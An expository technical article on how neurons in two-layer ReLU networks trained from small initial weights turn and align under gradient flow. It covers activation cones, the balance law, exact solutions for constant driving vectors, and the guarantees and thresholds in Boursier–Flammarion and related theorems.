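# Small initial weights in ReLU networks: when neurons keep their starting directions and when they do not

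## Background: neurons, activation cones and gradient flow

A neural network's starting weights are usually drawn at random, at a scale that has to be chosen. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), this scale changes what the network learns. If the starting weights are very small, the output stays almost zero for some time early in training. The individual units, or neurons, can turn through large angles during this period, and the directions they reach affect which functions the network can fit afterwards. Researchers try to determine when neurons turn, when they keep their starting directions, and why.

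### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a network with two layers, which takes an input x (a list of d numbers) and returns a single number:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j · max(0, w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Each term of the sum is one neuron, with an input weight vector w_j of d numbers and an output weight a_j, a single number that may be negative. The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, and m is the width of the network. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, inside each neuron. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, handle the bias by appending a 1 to every input, which makes the bias one more entry of w_j.

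The training data are n pairs (x_k, y_k) of an input and a label. The loss is the average over the data of either the square loss ½(f(x_k) − y_k)² or, for labels of ±1, the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y_k f(x_k))). Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Theorists usually study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously and follow differential equations. The slope of the ReLU is undefined at zero. Theorists allow a range of slopes there, and common software sets the slope to 0.

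The starting weights are a fixed random draw with every number multiplied by a common factor λ, the initial scale, so small initial weights means small λ. Many papers also divide the weights by √m, where m is the network's width. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) does this, and its conditions on the draw then keep the initial output below λ²‖x‖ at any width. The scale is squared because each neuron multiplies an output weight by an input weight, so weights of size 0.001 give outputs of around a millionth.

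### Direction and norm

Any nonzero weight vector is a length times a unit vector: w = ‖w‖u, where ‖w‖ is the norm and u = w/‖w‖ is the direction. With a ReLU this split is more than bookkeeping, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every positive c. Doubling w doubles the neuron's output on every input, and

a · max(0, w·x) = a‖w‖ · max(0, u·x).

A neuron's direction alone determines which inputs it responds to and the relative sizes of those responses. The norm and the output weight only scale the responses. For one-dimensional inputs with the appended 1, a neuron's graph is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other, and the position of the kink depends only on the direction.

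Two ReLU neurons with the same direction can be replaced by one. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) shows that a₁·max(0, αw·x) + a₂·max(0, w·x) equals (αa₁ + a₂)·max(0, w·x) for positive α. A three-neuron network can therefore compute any function computed by a network with a thousand neurons but only three distinct directions. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, the merger is only approximate.

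Separating a neuron's direction from its norm is even more useful when the weights are small. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies a network whose input weights start at scale λ and whose output weights start at zero. It shows that the network's output stays of order mλ² over any fixed early stretch of training, so the neurons hardly influence one another and each direction follows its own path. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) plots w/‖w‖ to show only changes in direction. In one experiment with two-dimensional inputs and 1,000 neurons, the largest angle between a neuron and its eventual direction first fell below 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, at step 3,540, well before the network fitted the data.

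Gradient flow also keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant for each neuron. A neuron that starts balanced, with |a| = ‖w‖, therefore stays balanced, and its output weight a keeps the same sign.

### Activation cones

A neuron with weight vector w is active on a data point x_k if w·x_k is positive. Otherwise its output there is zero, and that point does not contribute to its gradient. An activation cone, which Maennel and colleagues call a "sector", is the set of all weight vectors that are active on a given subset of the data points and inactive on the rest. It is a cone because multiplying w by a positive number changes none of the signs, so the initial scale does not affect which cone a neuron starts in.

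Take three data points in the plane, x₁ = (−1, 1), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1). These are the one-dimensional inputs −1, 0 and 1 with the extra 1 appended, a rounded version of a data set that Boursier and Flammarion analyse. To draw the cones, draw through the origin the line perpendicular to each point. The three lines cut the plane into six wedges:

| Angle of w from the horizontal axis | Active on | Position of the neuron's kink |
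|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | x₂, x₃ | between −1 and 0 |
| 45° to 135° | x₁, x₂, x₃ | outside the data, or none |
| 135° to 180° | x₁, x₂ | between 0 and 1 |
| 180° to 225° | x₁ | between −1 and 0 |
| 225° to 315° | none | outside the data, or none |
| 315° to 360° | x₃ | between 0 and 1 |

A neuron with w = (2, 1) has inner products −1, 1 and 3 with the three points, so it is active on x₂ and x₃. It therefore lies in the wedge from 0° to 45°, at about 27°. The vector (0.002, 0.001) has the same angle and lies in the same wedge.

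Neurons between 225° and 315° output zero on all the data, so they receive no gradient and never move. In this example, a quarter of all random starting directions fall in this range. More data creates more cones, but n points in d dimensions produce at most on the order of n^d of them, so the growth is moderate when the dimension is low.

### Three ways of staying near the start

Papers on this subject often state that neurons do or do not remain close to their initialisation. Remaining close can mean that the weight vector hardly moves, that its direction hardly moves, or that it stays in its activation cone. Confusing these claims makes it easy to misread a theorem.

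Whether a weight vector "hardly moves" depends on whether the distance is measured in absolute terms or relative to the vector's starting length. A vector of length 0.001 that turns through a right angle without changing length moves only about 0.0014, but that is 1.4 times its starting length. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the distance moved by the starting norm. If a neuron has moved by a fraction r of its starting length, with r below 1, its direction has turned by at most arcsin r, so a 10% displacement allows a turn of less than 6 degrees. A small turn does not imply a small displacement, however, because a neuron can grow a thousandfold without turning.

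A neuron can also change cones when its direction barely changes. In the example, a neuron at 44° needs to turn only 2 degrees to become active on x₁. A neuron keeps its activation pattern as long as it turns by less than its angular distance to the nearest cone boundary.

A neuron can also stay in its cone while its direction changes a lot. Suppose the three points have labels 1, 0.1 and 1, the loss is the square loss, and a single balanced neuron with a positive output weight starts at 50° with norm 0.0001. It is active on all three points. While its output is negligible, gradient flow moves w along the driving vector, which is the average of the active data points, each weighted by its remaining error. Here that vector is (0, 0.7), so the horizontal coordinate of w stays nearly constant while the vertical one grows, and the neuron turns towards 90°. By time 5.3 it has reached 89° and is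 still active on all three points. The weight vector has moved 36 times its starting length, but its norm is still only 0.0037, and the neuron's output at x₃ is about 0.000014 against a label of 1.

If its output weight is positive, the neuron at 27° does not even stay in its activation cone. It is active only on x₂ and x₃, whose label-weighted average points at about 48°, just outside the cone. The neuron therefore crosses the 45° line, becomes active on x₁, and then turns toward the vertical like the other neuron. Making λ smaller does not prevent this. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) explains that when the weights are small, the rate at which their norms change shrinks with λ, but the rate at which their directions change does not.

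Some theorems guarantee only that a neuron stays in its cone. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) considers classification data in which points with the same label have positive inner products and points with different labels have negative ones. Its "directional convergence" result is that, after a bounded time, every neuron stays in one of three cones, where it is active on exactly the positive points, exactly the negative points, or no points. A neuron can still turn within its cone, and the norm of the whole weight matrix goes to infinity if each of the first two cones contains at least one neuron.

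Neurons can also leave their activation cones, even in a network with very few neurons. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes high-dimensional regression in a way that relies on stable activation patterns. In a simulation with 10 data points in 2,000 dimensions and four neurons, two with positive and two with negative output weights, the pattern became unstable, so the analysis no longer applied.

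### Where the subject came from

The study of these directions goes back to Maennel and colleagues, who trained a network of 200 neurons on five points on a line, with labels alternating between 1 and 0. With larger starting weights, the fitted curve was fairly arbitrary. When they kept the same random draw and shrank λ, the curve simplified, and at λ = 0.1 and below it looked like straight segments joining the points. The neurons' kinks first moved and lined up with one another while the loss stayed roughly constant, and only then did the loss fall. They argued that, in the limit of vanishing λ, the neurons converge to a finite set of directions that depends on the data but not on the width of the network. Because their argument covers only that limit, it gives no value of λ that is small enough and no bound on how long the neurons take to turn. Much of the later work, including that of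 Min and colleagues, addresses this gap.

The effect has since gone by several names, including quantization, weight clustering, alignment, directional convergence and condensation. It is easy to reproduce. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, show a planar example in which all the neurons point in just three directions after 3,000 steps of gradient descent from small weights. They caution that the usual approximation, which replaces the network's output with zero, holds only while the output is small.

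By contrast, in a separate line of work, also in 2018, several groups proved that very wide networks can reach zero training loss while their weights barely move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training and defined it as training in which the model behaves like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around its starting weights. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on data generated by three neurons. The network fitted the data from both small and large initial weights, but it recovered the three neurons' directions when the weights started small, and each weight moved only slightly when they started large. Reviews still treat the two lines of work as separate traditions. For instance, *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) covers them in adjacent paragraphs.

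### Two meanings of "linear"

Confusingly, both traditions describe the start of training as nearly linear. In the lazy-training literature, the linear regime is the one where the weights hardly change, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses "lazy" as a synonym for it. Xu and colleagues follow this usage and classify small initial weights as part of the nonlinear regime. Yet *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) has a section on "effective linear dynamics" for small weights, the case in which neurons turn and gather. Both traditions also prefer an initial output close to zero, which adds to the confusion.

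In lazy training, the network's output is approximately linear in the displacement of the weights from their starting point, whereas in the small-weight case the velocity of the weights is approximately linear in the weights themselves. The neuron that began at 50° follows such a linear system, in which its vertical coordinate grows at 0.7 times its output weight and its output weight grows at 0.7 times its vertical coordinate. The solution grows exponentially in one direction, which turns the neuron.

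Chizat and colleagues point out that the true and linearised paths always agree at the start of training, and that lazy training is special because they still agree at the end. For this neuron they agree only briefly. At time 0.1 the linearised model's vertical coordinate is within half a percent of the true value, but by time 5.3 it is 0.00045, while the true value is 0.0037. The output is still negligible in both cases, so their losses look the same at a glance.

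Even the linear law for the velocities depends on the network having two layers. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) studies networks without ReLU, in which every layer is a plain matrix, and finds that with three or more layers the motion near zero is already nonlinear.

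## How one neuron turns while its weights are small

In the three-point example, the neurons that started at 50° and 27° turned because gradient flow moved their weights along the driving vector D. Two equations describe this motion. While D is constant, their exact solution gives a neuron's direction at any time and shows how that direction depends on the initial scale.

### The equations of motion

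Let e_k be minus the slope of the loss at data point k with respect to the network's output there. It is positive where raising the output lowers the loss. For the square loss, e_k = y_k − f(x_k). For the logistic loss, e_k = y_k/(1 + exp(y_k f(x_k))), which is y_k/2 while the output is zero. A neuron's driving vector is

D = (1/n) Σ e_k x_k, summed over the points with w·x_k > 0.

Gradient flow moves each weight at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight. Raising a by a small amount h raises the output at x_k by h·max(0, w·x_k), so the loss falls by h(w·D). Moving w by a small vector v raises the output at each active point by a(v·x_k) and leaves the inactive points alone, so the loss falls by a(v·D). Therefore

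da/dt = w·D and dw/dt = aD.

Boursier and Flammarion use this pair for a general class of losses. They also cover leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope γ on the negative side, so inactive points enter D with weight γ. The rest of the network appears only in the e_k. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) makes the same point for a broader family of two-layer networks, whose neurons interact only through the remaining error.

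Maennel and colleagues sum the loss over the n data points instead of averaging it, which multiplies D by n and divides every time by n.

### The balance law

The law that gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant follows from the two equations in two lines:

d(a²)/dt = 2a(da/dt) = 2a(w·D)

d(‖w‖²)/dt = 2w·(dw/dt) = 2a(w·D).

The proof does not require small weights or a constant D, so under gradient flow the law holds throughout training. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves the version for deep networks, in which the squared norm of each hidden neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays fixed.

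The law relies on the fact that doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives an identity that measures how far the law fails for other activation functions. The law also fails for finite steps. One gradient step of size η changes a² − ‖w‖² by η²((w·D)² − a²‖D‖²), because only the first-order terms in η cancel. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds that, in a model with two scalar weights, this drift is systematically towards flatter parts of the loss.

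The balance law also implies that a neuron's output weight a can change sign only if |a| < ‖w‖ at the start. If |a| starts larger than ‖w‖, then a² always exceeds a fixed positive number, so a cannot reach zero. If the two start equal, both can shrink towards zero but never reach it.

No similar law keeps a neuron's direction constant. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proves that the commonly reported conserved quantities, such as a² − ‖w‖² for two-layer ReLU networks, are the complete set that every gradient flow on a given architecture preserves. Anything else that stays constant does so because of the particular data or stage of training.

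### Why a smaller neuron does not turn more slowly

Split the velocity aD into a part along the direction u = w/‖w‖ and a part perpendicular to it. The first changes the norm and the second turns the neuron:

d‖w‖/dt = a(u·D)

du/dt = (a/‖w‖) · (D − (u·D)u).

The last bracket is the part of D perpendicular to w. Its length is ‖D‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and D. The neuron therefore turns at (|a|/‖w‖)·‖D‖ sin θ radians per unit of time, towards D if a is positive and towards −D if a is negative.

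Multiplying all the starting weights by λ does not change the ratio |a|/‖w‖. For a balanced neuron the ratio is 1 and the balance law keeps it at 1, so the norm drops out of the turning equation. Two balanced neurons that start in the same direction, one with norm 0.001 and the other with norm 0.000000001, therefore point the same way for as long as they have the same D. The smaller neuron moves more slowly because its velocity aD is proportional to a, but it also has a proportionally shorter distance to cover to turn through a given angle.

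Maennel and colleagues write the dynamics in polar coordinates. With r = ln ‖w‖, a balanced neuron with positive output weight obeys dr/dt = u·D, and neither this equation nor the one for u contains r. For a finite initial scale λ, Min and colleagues show that the true velocity of each direction in a network of m neurons differs from the formula by at most order λn√m, over a period whose length grows like ln(1/λ). In their classification setting, every neuron reaches its final cone within a time of order (ln n)/√μ, where μ measures how well the data separate. This bound does not depend on λ. The initial scale therefore affects how accurate the formula is and how long it holds, but not the speed it predicts.

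A small neuron's norm changes slowly in absolute terms, because d‖w‖/dt carries the small factor a. But the norm of a balanced neuron grows at the proportional rate u·D = ‖D‖ cos θ, which is comparable to the turning rate ‖D‖ sin θ. Papers often say that small neurons change direction much faster than they change norm, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* does, but this is true only of absolute changes in norm.

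Neurons that start out pointing almost directly away from D turn very slowly at first because of the factor sin θ. Boursier and Flammarion therefore exclude a small set of such neurons from their alignment theorem.

When a neuron is not balanced, the ratio |a|/‖w‖ changes over time. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) write the turning rate in terms of the conserved difference a² − ‖w‖² and the product a‖w‖, but their coefficient simplifies to the same |a|/‖w‖. Once both weights have grown well beyond their starting sizes, the fixed difference between their squares becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 1. Networks whose two layers start at very different scales behave differently before that point, and a later section covers them.

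The ratio has a large effect in the training scheme of *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026). There the output weights adapt infinitely faster than the input weights, so they always minimize the loss for the current input weights. At this minimum the loss has zero slope in a, which gives w·D = 0. D is therefore perpendicular to w, and the neuron turns without changing its norm. The best a is also inversely proportional to ‖w‖, because their product sets the neuron's contribution. This makes the turning rate proportional to 1/‖w(0)‖², so a neuron with a tenth of the norm turns a hundred times as fast. In the paper, a single neuron of vanishing norm turns while the pretrained neurons around it stay fixed.

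### The solution while D is constant

While the network's output is negligible, each e_k keeps the value it has at zero output. If the neuron also stays in its activation cone, D is constant and the equations become linear.

Let p be the component of w along D, that is, w·D/‖D‖, and let q be the part of w perpendicular to D. The velocity aD has no perpendicular part, so q never changes. The other two quantities drive each other:

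dp/dt = ‖D‖a and da/dt = ‖D‖p.

With s = ‖D‖t, the solution, which Maennel and colleagues also give, is

p(t) = p(0) cosh s + a(0) sinh s

a(t) = a(0) cosh s + p(0) sinh s.

Here cosh s = (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2 and sinh s = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/2. The sum a + p grows like eˢ and the difference a − p decays like e⁻ˢ, so the neuron soon has a ≈ p and both grow exponentially. The angle to D satisfies tan θ = ‖q‖/p whenever p is positive. The neuron turns toward D because its component p along D outgrows the perpendicular part q, which stays at its original size.

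The solution also says how long a direction can survive. The whole displacement of w lies along D and has length

p(0)(cosh s − 1) + a(0) sinh s.

Unless it starts along D, the neuron stays near its starting direction only while this growth is small compared with ‖w(0)‖. For a balanced neuron with positive a, the growth at early times is about s‖w(0)‖, so the neuron keeps its direction only while t is much shorter than 1/‖D‖, which again does not depend on the initial scale.

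For a balanced neuron with positive output weight, the angle has a simpler formula:

tan(θ(t)/2) = tan(θ(0)/2) · e⁻ˢ.

While θ is small, it halves every 0.69/‖D‖ units of time.

A neuron's starting direction fades, but it still affects the norm. At late times a balanced neuron has norm close to ‖w(0)‖ · (1 + cos θ(0))/2 · eˢ, so a neuron that began closer to D ends up larger. If two neurons have the same D and equal starting norms, but one starts at 35° from D and the other at 80°, their norms at late times are in the ratio 1.55 to 1 and their contributions a‖w‖ to the output are in the ratio 2.4 to 1.

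*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* proves that the same pattern holds for stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, Gaussian inputs and a linear target. Averaged over these inputs, the pull on w points along the target's weight vector (or opposite to it, for a negative output weight) whatever the direction of w, so it does not matter if w crosses from one cone to another. The quantity (|a| + p)/2, with p measured towards the neuron's eventual direction, grows by a constant factor per step, while (|a| − p)/2 decays and the perpendicular part stays near its initial size. At the end of the early phase, each neuron's contribution is proportional to the square of its initial (|a| + p)/2, up to a small relative error. The theorem allows the sizes of the two layers to differ by up to 25%, but requires every neuron to start within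 120° of its eventual direction, which keeps the growing quantity positive.

### Two data points and one neuron

Take two data points, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), both with label 1, and the square loss averaged over them. A balanced neuron with a positive output weight starts at 80° from x₁. It is active on both points, and while its output is negligible,

D = ½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (½, ½).

This vector has length 0.707 and points at 45°, so the neuron starts 35° away from it. Both components of D are positive, so both components of w grow and the neuron cannot leave its cone.

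The half-angle formula gives ln(tan 17.5°/tan 0.5°)/0.707, or about 5.1, as the time at which θ reaches 1°. With a learning rate of 0.01, this takes roughly 510 steps of gradient descent. The perpendicular part of w is fixed, so the norm grows by a factor of sin 35°/sin 1°, or about 33, in that time. The table follows this neuron and a second one that starts in the same direction with an output weight a hundredth of its norm.

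| Time | Angle to D, balanced neuron | Norm of balanced neuron, relative to start | Angle to D, neuron with a(0) = 0.01‖w(0)‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35° | 1 | 35° |
| 1 | 17.7° | 1.9 | 28.9° |
| 2 | 8.8° | 3.8 | 17.6° |
| 3 | 4.3° | 7.6 | 9.3° |
| 4 | 2.1° | 15.4 | 4.7° |
| 5 | 1.1° | 31.2 | 2.3° |

The angles are the same for every starting norm as long as D stays constant, but whether D stays constant depends on the starting norm. If the neuron starts with norm 0.001, it has norm 0.033 when it comes within 1° of D. Its outputs at the two points are then about 0.0008, compared with labels of 1, so D has hardly changed, which is consistent with the assumption that it stays constant.

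If the neuron starts with norm 0.1, the same formula predicts a final norm of 3.3 and outputs of about 7.5 and 7.8. The outputs cannot grow that large, because the formula assumes that D is constant, while the errors e_k and D both shrink as the outputs approach 1. The formula is still fairly accurate for most of the turn. When the angle has fallen to 9°, it predicts outputs of around 0.1, and D has shrunk by only about a tenth. The neuron also ends at 45° in either case, because a single neuron can fit both labels only in that direction.

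Lowering the starting norm from 0.001 to 0.000001 leaves the turning time at 5.1 but lengthens the time the neuron needs to become large. With D held constant, the norm would reach 1 at about t = 9.9 in the first case and t = 19.7 in the second. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, generalise this example to many perpendicular points and find the same separation between turning and growth as the starting scale λ goes to zero. Escaping from zero takes a time proportional to ln(1/λ) (they write α for λ), and the turning becomes instantaneous when time is measured in that unit.

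A neuron with a negative output weight turns away from D. If it starts balanced at 80°, it reaches 90° at about t = 0.39 and stops being active on x₁. Its driving vector is then (0, ½), which lies along w, so the neuron stops turning after only 10°. From then on its norm halves every 1.4 units of time, so its contribution shrinks toward zero.

### Starting with a small output weight

The second neuron in the table has a hundredth of the balanced neuron's output weight, so at first it turns at a hundredth of the speed. It speeds up because a grows at the rate w·D, which does not depend on a, and by t = 1 a has increased 64-fold. If a stayed fixed, the neuron would keep its direction for a long time. The neuron takes 0.89 units of time to turn its first 5°, against 0.23 for the balanced neuron. Its angle to D is about 29° at t = 1, against 18°, and falls to 1° at about t = 6.2, only 1.1 later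 than the balanced neuron's.

Making the output weight still smaller adds almost nothing to this delay. With a(0) = 0 the neuron arrives 1.13 later than the balanced one, because it starts with a large component along D and that component makes a grow immediately. In general the delay is

(1/‖D‖) · ln[(‖w(0)‖ + p(0)) / (a(0) + p(0))].

The delay becomes long only if a(0) + p(0) is very small, meaning the output weight is tiny and w is nearly perpendicular to D. Even then, it grows only logarithmically as a(0) + p(0) shrinks. For a neuron exactly perpendicular to a driving vector of the same length, with a(0) = 0.01‖w(0)‖, the delay is 6.5.

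If a(0) + p(0) is negative, the output weight passes through zero, changes sign, and the neuron turns towards −D instead. This requires |a| < ‖w‖ and a driving vector that points away from the neuron. It cannot happen in the two-point example while the outputs are below the labels, since w·D is then positive for every active neuron.

Min and colleagues observed a delayed turn of this kind in a larger network. They trained 50 neurons to tell apart images of the digits 0 and 1, after subtracting the average image, and drew every weight independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.000001. Each neuron had 784 input weights, one per pixel, and a single output weight, so its norm ‖w‖ was typically around 28 times as large as |a|. Because of this imbalance, output weights could change sign, so they grouped the neurons by the current sign of a instead of the initial one. The neurons started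 nearly perpendicular to the summed images of each class but aligned well with those sums after about 2,000 steps. The weights began to grow noticeably only after about 3,000 steps, and the alignment weakened again once the loss began to fall.

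## What a threshold on the initial norm guarantees

The formulas for a turning neuron assume that the network's output is negligible, but neurons can grow exponentially while they turn. A theorem about small initial weights must therefore show that the output stays small for long enough. The usual proof bounds how fast a neuron can grow, which keeps the output small for a time proportional to ln(1/λ). This bound limits the neurons' norms but not their directions, and lowering λ gives them more time to turn.

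### How long the output stays small

Suppose every neuron starts with |a| ≥ ‖w‖, which the balance law then preserves. The output weight changes at the rate w·D, so

|da/dt| ≤ ‖w‖‖D‖ ≤ |a|‖D‖.

Let D_max be the largest length that the driving vector D can have, over all activation patterns, when the network's output is zero. If D kept its zero-output value, |a(t)| would grow at a rate of at most D_max |a(t)|, so it would be at most |a(0)| exp(D_max t).

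But D depends on the output, and the output depends on the weights that the bound is supposed to control. Boursier and Flammarion get round this by choosing a number ε between 0 and 1/3 and considering the first time at which the squared output weights sum to λ^(2−4ε). Before that time the output at x is at most λ^(2−4ε)‖x‖, because each neuron contributes at most |a|‖w‖‖x‖ ≤ a²‖x‖. D is then so close to its zero-output value that, for small λ, the error at most doubles the growth exponent. Up to the time

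τ = ε ln(1/λ)/D_max,

no output weight therefore grows by more than a factor of λ^(−2ε). The squared output weights sum to at most λ² at the start, so they cannot reach λ^(2−4ε) before τ. With λ = 0.000001 and ε = 1/4, for example, the neurons can grow up to a thousandfold while the output stays below 0.000001‖x‖.

Min and colleagues had used the same exponential bound in their 2023 paper on classification. For perpendicular inputs, *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) gives a time window of ε ln(1/λ)/‖D₊‖, where D₊ is the driving vector that the positively labelled points produce.

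Inside the window the errors e_k, through which the neurons interact, are almost constant, so each neuron follows its own equation.

### The function that neurons climb

For a unit vector u, let D(u) be the driving vector, at zero output, of a neuron pointing along u, and define

G(u) = u·D(u) = (1/n) Σ e_k max(0, u·x_k).

G is large when the neuron responds strongly at the points where a higher output would reduce the loss. The gradient of G along the unit sphere is D − (u·D)u, the bracketed term in the turning equation. The direction of a balanced neuron therefore follows the steepest ascent of G if its output weight is positive and the steepest descent if it is negative.

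Within one activation cone, D(u) is constant, so G is linear and has at most one critical direction there. That direction exists only if the cone's driving vector lies in the cone or in its reflection through the origin. Boursier and Flammarion, following Maennel and colleagues, call a nonzero driving vector with this property extremal.

In the three-point example with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, G is zero for directions between 225° and 315°. It rises to 0.33 at 0°, 0.49 at 45° and 0.7 at 90°, then falls symmetrically back to zero at 225°. The only extremal vector is (0, 0.7), at 90°. The wedge from 0° to 45° contains no extremal vector, which is why the neuron at 27° left it.

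### Boursier and Flammarion's theorem

The theorem covers two-layer networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units under gradient flow. Each neuron's initial weights are λ/√m times a random draw. In the draw, the output weight is at least as large as the norm of the input weights, and the squared output weights average at most 1. The data come from a continuous distribution, which rules out coincidences such as a driving vector lying exactly on the edge of its cone. G must have no saddle points, which are critical directions from which it rises one way and falls another.

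Each neuron must meet two conditions. First, it must not start too close to the direction opposite the one it turns towards. For a balanced neuron, "too close" means within an angle of arcsin α₀, where α₀ is a positive number fixed in advance. Second, if the neuron reaches zero, it must stay there. Balanced neurons meet this condition automatically because they never reach zero.

Under these assumptions, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the growth bound holds up to τ for every λ below some threshold λ*. At time τ, a neuron that meets the conditions may have switched off on every data point, in which case it never moves again. Otherwise it points along an extremal vector or directly opposite to one, up to an error that vanishes as λ shrinks. Neurons with positive output weights end up near local maxima of G, and those with negative output weights end up near local minima.

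The proof follows g = (w/a)·D, which for a balanced neuron with a positive output weight is ‖D‖ cos θ. It obeys

dg/dt ≈ ‖D‖² − g²,

with an error of order λ^(2−4ε). As long as the neuron's driving vector lies outside its current cone, the right-hand side stays above a fixed positive number. Since g can never exceed D_max, this stage ends after a time that does not depend on λ. By then the neuron has switched off or has reached a cone that holds a critical direction. In a cone that contains its own driving vector, it approaches that vector exponentially.

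Neurons usually have few directions to align with. Boursier and Flammarion count one or two extremal vectors in most earlier papers that follow training from start to finish, and four in a paper on XOR data, where a label depends on whether two signs agree. For networks with more layers, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) shows a similar early stage in which weights stay small but converge in direction, although Chou and colleagues call extending such results to deeper ReLU networks "widely open".

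### What the threshold looks like in an example

Boursier and Flammarion give a formula for the threshold λ*. It does not depend on the width m, because they divide the starting weights by √m, so the theorem still holds as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This improves on thresholds that shrink as the network grows. However, λ* does depend on the smallest angle by which any driving vector lies outside its own cone, which is only 2.7° in the three-point example.

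The table applies the formula to that example with α₀ = 0.05. The last column follows a balanced neuron that has a positive output weight and starts at 50°, which is 40° from its driving vector.

| ε | Threshold λ* | Window τ at the threshold | Neuron's angle to D at τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.84 | 23° |
| 0.2 | 0.00039 | 2.2 | 8.6° |
| 0.3 | 0.0000076 | 5.1 | 1.2° |

A larger ε gives a longer window but requires smaller weights. At ε = 0.1 the theorem applies to fairly large weights, but the window ends before the neuron has completed half its turn.

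The bound on the alignment error also contains a constant, which is very large in the proof. Boursier and Flammarion trained 200,000 balanced neurons from λ = 0.001 on three points on a line, at −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. By the end of the early phase, every neuron with a positive output weight was either aligned with the single extremal vector or inactive on all the data, as the theorem predicts. But the proof's constant for these data is at least e⁵³, so the error bound is informative only when λ is below about 10⁻⁶⁹. The theorem's constants therefore don't indicate how small the weights need to be in practice.

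### A window with explicit constants

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, give a window whose length can be computed directly. Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier to map all examples of a class to nearly the same internal features. Their network has m neurons and K classes, with K above 2, and each neuron has a vector of K output weights with the same norm as its input weights. They write ε for the initial scale λ. If X_max is the length of the longest input and λ is at most √K/(16 X_max √m), then up to the time

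T = ln(1/(√m λ)) / (4nX_max)

every neuron satisfies ‖w‖² ≤ λ/√m, and the output stays below 2λX_max√m.

The factor n appears because they sum the loss over the data. Averaging the loss removes it, and the window becomes ln(1/(√m λ))/(4X_max). This window is Boursier and Flammarion's τ at ε = 1/4, with √m λ in place of their λ (their starting weights already include a factor of 1/√m) and X_max in place of D_max.

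The table assumes inputs of length at most 1, 50 neurons and an averaged loss. The last column compares the window with the time a neuron needs to turn, for a balanced neuron with a single output weight and a driving vector of length 0.5 that starts 60° from the neuron's direction.

| λ | Window | Steps at learning rate 0.01 | Neuron's angle to D when the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 124 | 35° |
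| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 | 296 | 15° |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 | 469 | 6.3° |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.4 | 642 | 2.7° |

The window is short, and making the weights a billion times smaller lengthens it only about fivefold, from 124 steps to 642. With the summed loss and 1,000 data points, the window in the first row would last 0.0012 units of time.

The equations for the separate neurons also become more accurate as λ falls. With three classes, Min and colleagues bound the error in each direction's velocity by about 0.065 radians per unit of time at λ = 0.001, and by a thousandth of that at λ = 10⁻⁶. The true output may well stay small for longer than the guaranteed window, because the guarantee assumes that every neuron grows as fast as the longest input could make it grow.

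### A small norm does not keep a neuron in its cone

The growth bound allows a neuron to grow by a factor of λ^(−2ε), which increases as λ falls, so a neuron that starts smaller may move further relative to its starting length. The bound therefore does not imply that a neuron with a small enough starting norm stays in the activation cone where it began, although these thresholds are often read this way.

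The turning equation guarantees that a neuron stays in its cone, but only for a fixed time. While the output is negligible, a balanced neuron turns by at most about D_max radians per unit of time. If the nearest boundary of its cone is φ radians away, the neuron cannot reach it before about time φ/D_max. This time does not depend on λ, whereas the window ε ln(1/λ)/D_max grows without limit as λ shrinks. Once λ is below exp(−φ/ε), the window is longer than the time the neuron is guaranteed to stay in its cone.

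In the three-point example, the neuron that starts at 27° with a positive output weight is 18° from the boundary at 45°. It is certain to stay in its cone until time 0.46, but it does not cross the boundary until about 4.2. With ε = 1/4 and λ = 0.001, the window lasts 2.5 units of time, so the neuron is still in its first cone when the window closes. Reducing λ to 0.000001 extends the window to 4.9, and the neuron leaves the cone before the window closes.

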